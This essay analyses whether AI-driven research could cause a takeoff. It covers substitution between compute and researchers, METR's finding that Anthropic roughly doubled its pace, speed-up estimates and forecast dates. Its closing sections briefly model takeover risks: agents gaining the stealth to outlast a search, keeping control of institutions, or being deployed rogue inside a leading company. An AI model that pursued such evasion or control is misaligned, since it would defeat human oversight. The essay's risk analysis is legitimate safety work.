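An AI researcher can think of a better training method in seconds, but somebody still has to test it on expensive chips. Whether the need for testing stops a takeoff depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*.

If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, and growth accelerates whenever *λ* exceeds *δ*, as before. If *σ* is exactly 1 and the two inputs matter equally, *λ* must be more than twice *δ* for growth to accelerate. If *σ* is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. With *σ* at 0.5 and equal weights, ten times as much thinking raises effective research effort by 82%, and a million times as much only doubles it. An explosion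 would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could also have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so the mix of the two that companies chose should show how easily one replaces the other. When they measured raw computing power, *σ* was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But larger models need larger experiments, and when they instead measured the number of experiments near the size of the best models, *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra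 thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version to believe. The researchers had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

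In METR's July note, two of the economists behind "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" describe other ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Companies might run short of data, or AI might become very good at AI research without improving as much at anything else. The economists did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

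### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on that relationship comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

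METR's estimate of a doubled pace, with its range of 1.3 to 3 times, covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The index can score a model that hasn't been run on every test. Fitting two straight lines to the scores over time shows whether the points gained per year have increased. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

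Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR's own time horizons also show no obvious doubling of pace, since the doubling time in its November update is no shorter than its January estimate for models released since 2024.

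Public models may lag behind progress inside the company. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks this rules out a one-time jump with the Mythos models as the whole explanation. The increase does make that explanation less likely, but it can't show how much of the gain would carry over to messy work that a computer can't grade.

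METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. An earlier acceleration certainly had a different cause. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, not to AI doing research.

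People still do the most important parts of model training. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

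### The evidence Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a working method for speeding up research would help a rival a great deal. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other specialists might have read it differently.

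METR's staff did not all agree. One of them had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. The main finding still deserves some trust because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

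Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a public report in August, the company described the help from AI as significant but not enough to double the speed of its research. In a private version of that report, the company gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought it was more likely to have overestimated the speedup than underestimated it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

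### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

The first assumption is that capability depends on software multiplied by training compute, and that only software has sped up. If software used to supply 62% of the growth, as estimates of algorithmic progress and computing power imply, then doubling total growth means raising software's contribution from 62 points to 162, so software has to improve 2.6 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

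The second assumption is that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, with *σ* equal to 1. The pace of software progress then depends on the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The third is that ideas get harder to find. Anthropic has been using up the easier ones faster than before, while its human workforce has grown at roughly the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the speed-up needed is now about tenfold.

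Cotra compares the speed-up in AI research to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating.

The result depends heavily on METR's starting figure, which is uncertain. The table repeats the first two steps for METR's central estimate and both ends of its range, keeping software's share at 62%.

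| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of software progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

The assumption of equal importance matters just as much. If labour counts for two-thirds of research effort instead of half, a 2.6-fold acceleration in software requires researchers to be only about four times as fast. If it counts for one-third, they have to be about 18 times as fast. If experiments were as hard to replace as in the example with *σ* at 0.5, no amount of AI labour could have produced a 2.6-fold acceleration. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, a shortage of experiments has not yet limited Anthropic that much.

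Cotra finds weak support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the speed-up at about twelvefold. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the speed-up in nearly the same way as Cotra and considers even a fourfold one very unlikely for the Mythos model of that time. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

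Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires *λ* to exceed *δ*, and measuring today's pace can't show whether it does.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project's November update starts from METR's finding. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that came five months earlier than in their *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's best human researchers.

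| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Recent pace continues with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The second row is the most relevant to the argument from steady progress, because it reaches automated research in 2027 without any further feedback. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since all of them rely on data from Anthropic and the last one relies on the staff reports. A model that gave the current acceleration a less than 4% chance also needs to be fixed before anyone trusts the next date it predicts. The group could not firmly conclude what had gone wrong. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all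 white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be important without raising the overall pace of progress, if it only replaced other sources of progress, such as easy gains that had run out. The remark is therefore much weaker evidence of an acceleration than METR's measurements at Anthropic.

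### A doubled pace that holds

Between no acceleration and a runaway, AI could double the pace of progress once, after which the pace holds. This doesn't need an improbable balance of forces. If AI does all the research and the computing power for running it grows at a rate *k*, software progress settles at

*λk* / (*δ* − *λ*)

whenever *λ* is smaller than *δ*. Suppose *λ* is half of *δ*, and computing power grows as fast as human research effort used to. Software then improves exactly twice as fast as before, and keeps doing so for as long as companies add chips at that rate. For capability as a whole to double in pace, *λ* would have to be a little over three-fifths of *δ*.

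MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why the change could be larger. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. Replacing people with AI would therefore greatly raise the growth rate of research effort, even if each improvement helped the next too little to cause an explosion. But if experiments are hard to replace, the pace would depend on how fast the computing power for them grows.

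Doubling the pace halves *d*, so the time needed to close a gap of *n* doublings also halves, from *n* × *d* to *n* × *d*/2, whatever the size of the gap. The table applies this to the steady-pace estimates, counting from December 2026.

| Target | Steady pace | Pace doubles now and holds |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month horizon on METR's tests | 4 to 11 months | 2 to 6 months |
| Work-year horizon on METR's tests | 17 to 37 months | 8 to 19 months |
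| Work-month horizon on real research tasks | About 29 months | About 15 months |
| Work-year horizon on real research tasks | About 4 years | About 2 years |

The last column could count the same acceleration twice. METR's recent doubling times already include models that Anthropic built with a great deal of help from AI, so the steady-pace figures may already reflect part of the acceleration. The last column therefore applies only if the pace doubles again from its present level. A later doubling also saves less time. If the gap would take 24 months to close at a steady pace and the pace doubles after 12, agents close it in 18.

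A faster pace can still determine whether defences are ready in time. Four doublings at four months each take 16 months, which leaves time for a defence that needs a year. At twice the pace, they take eight months, and the same defence is ready four months too late.

If research sped up at only one or two companies, that would also change who faces the danger first. A company that holds back a model for four months would be two doublings ahead of what the public can test, instead of one. Developers of open-weight models might fall further behind, which would give hospitals and power companies more time, but the risk of a rogue deployment inside the leading company would grow.

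### What a takeoff would add

A takeoff would make AI agents capable of a fast computer attack only slightly sooner. If they are only a few doublings away from that ability, ordinary progress will get them there within a year or two, so an acceleration that takes a year to build up would bring the date forward by only a few months.

A takeoff matters much more for harms that require lasting control. Nobody knows how many doublings would give agents the judgement and stealth to outlast a determined search, or the allies to keep control of an institution. At a steady pace, these abilities could take many years to develop, which would leave time even to pass new laws. A takeoff could compress those years into months and make agents far more capable than humans, and evidence about their present weaknesses would then be of little use.

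A takeoff would also require some of these abilities. AI can't yet run the most important parts of model training alone, and on METR's open-ended research tasks, agents are similarly weak at choosing what to work on when feedback is slow. An agent that overcame this weakness could automate more research and would probably also be better at planning a long campaign. Automated research would therefore be evidence that agents had overcome one obstacle to a robust deployment, but not that they had learned to hide or could do physical work.

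Defenders could also use automated research to find and repair software flaws or build better monitoring. It would help least with the slowest defences, such as new laws, because legislatures do not speed up in proportion to AI research.

A takeoff would not change whether an agent has harmful goals or whether somebody directs it to do harm. Ruling out a takeoff would not make defenders safe either. If a shortage of chips makes runaway growth impossible, *λ* and *δ* no longer matter much, but agents that need five more doublings will still complete them in 20 months if each takes four months.
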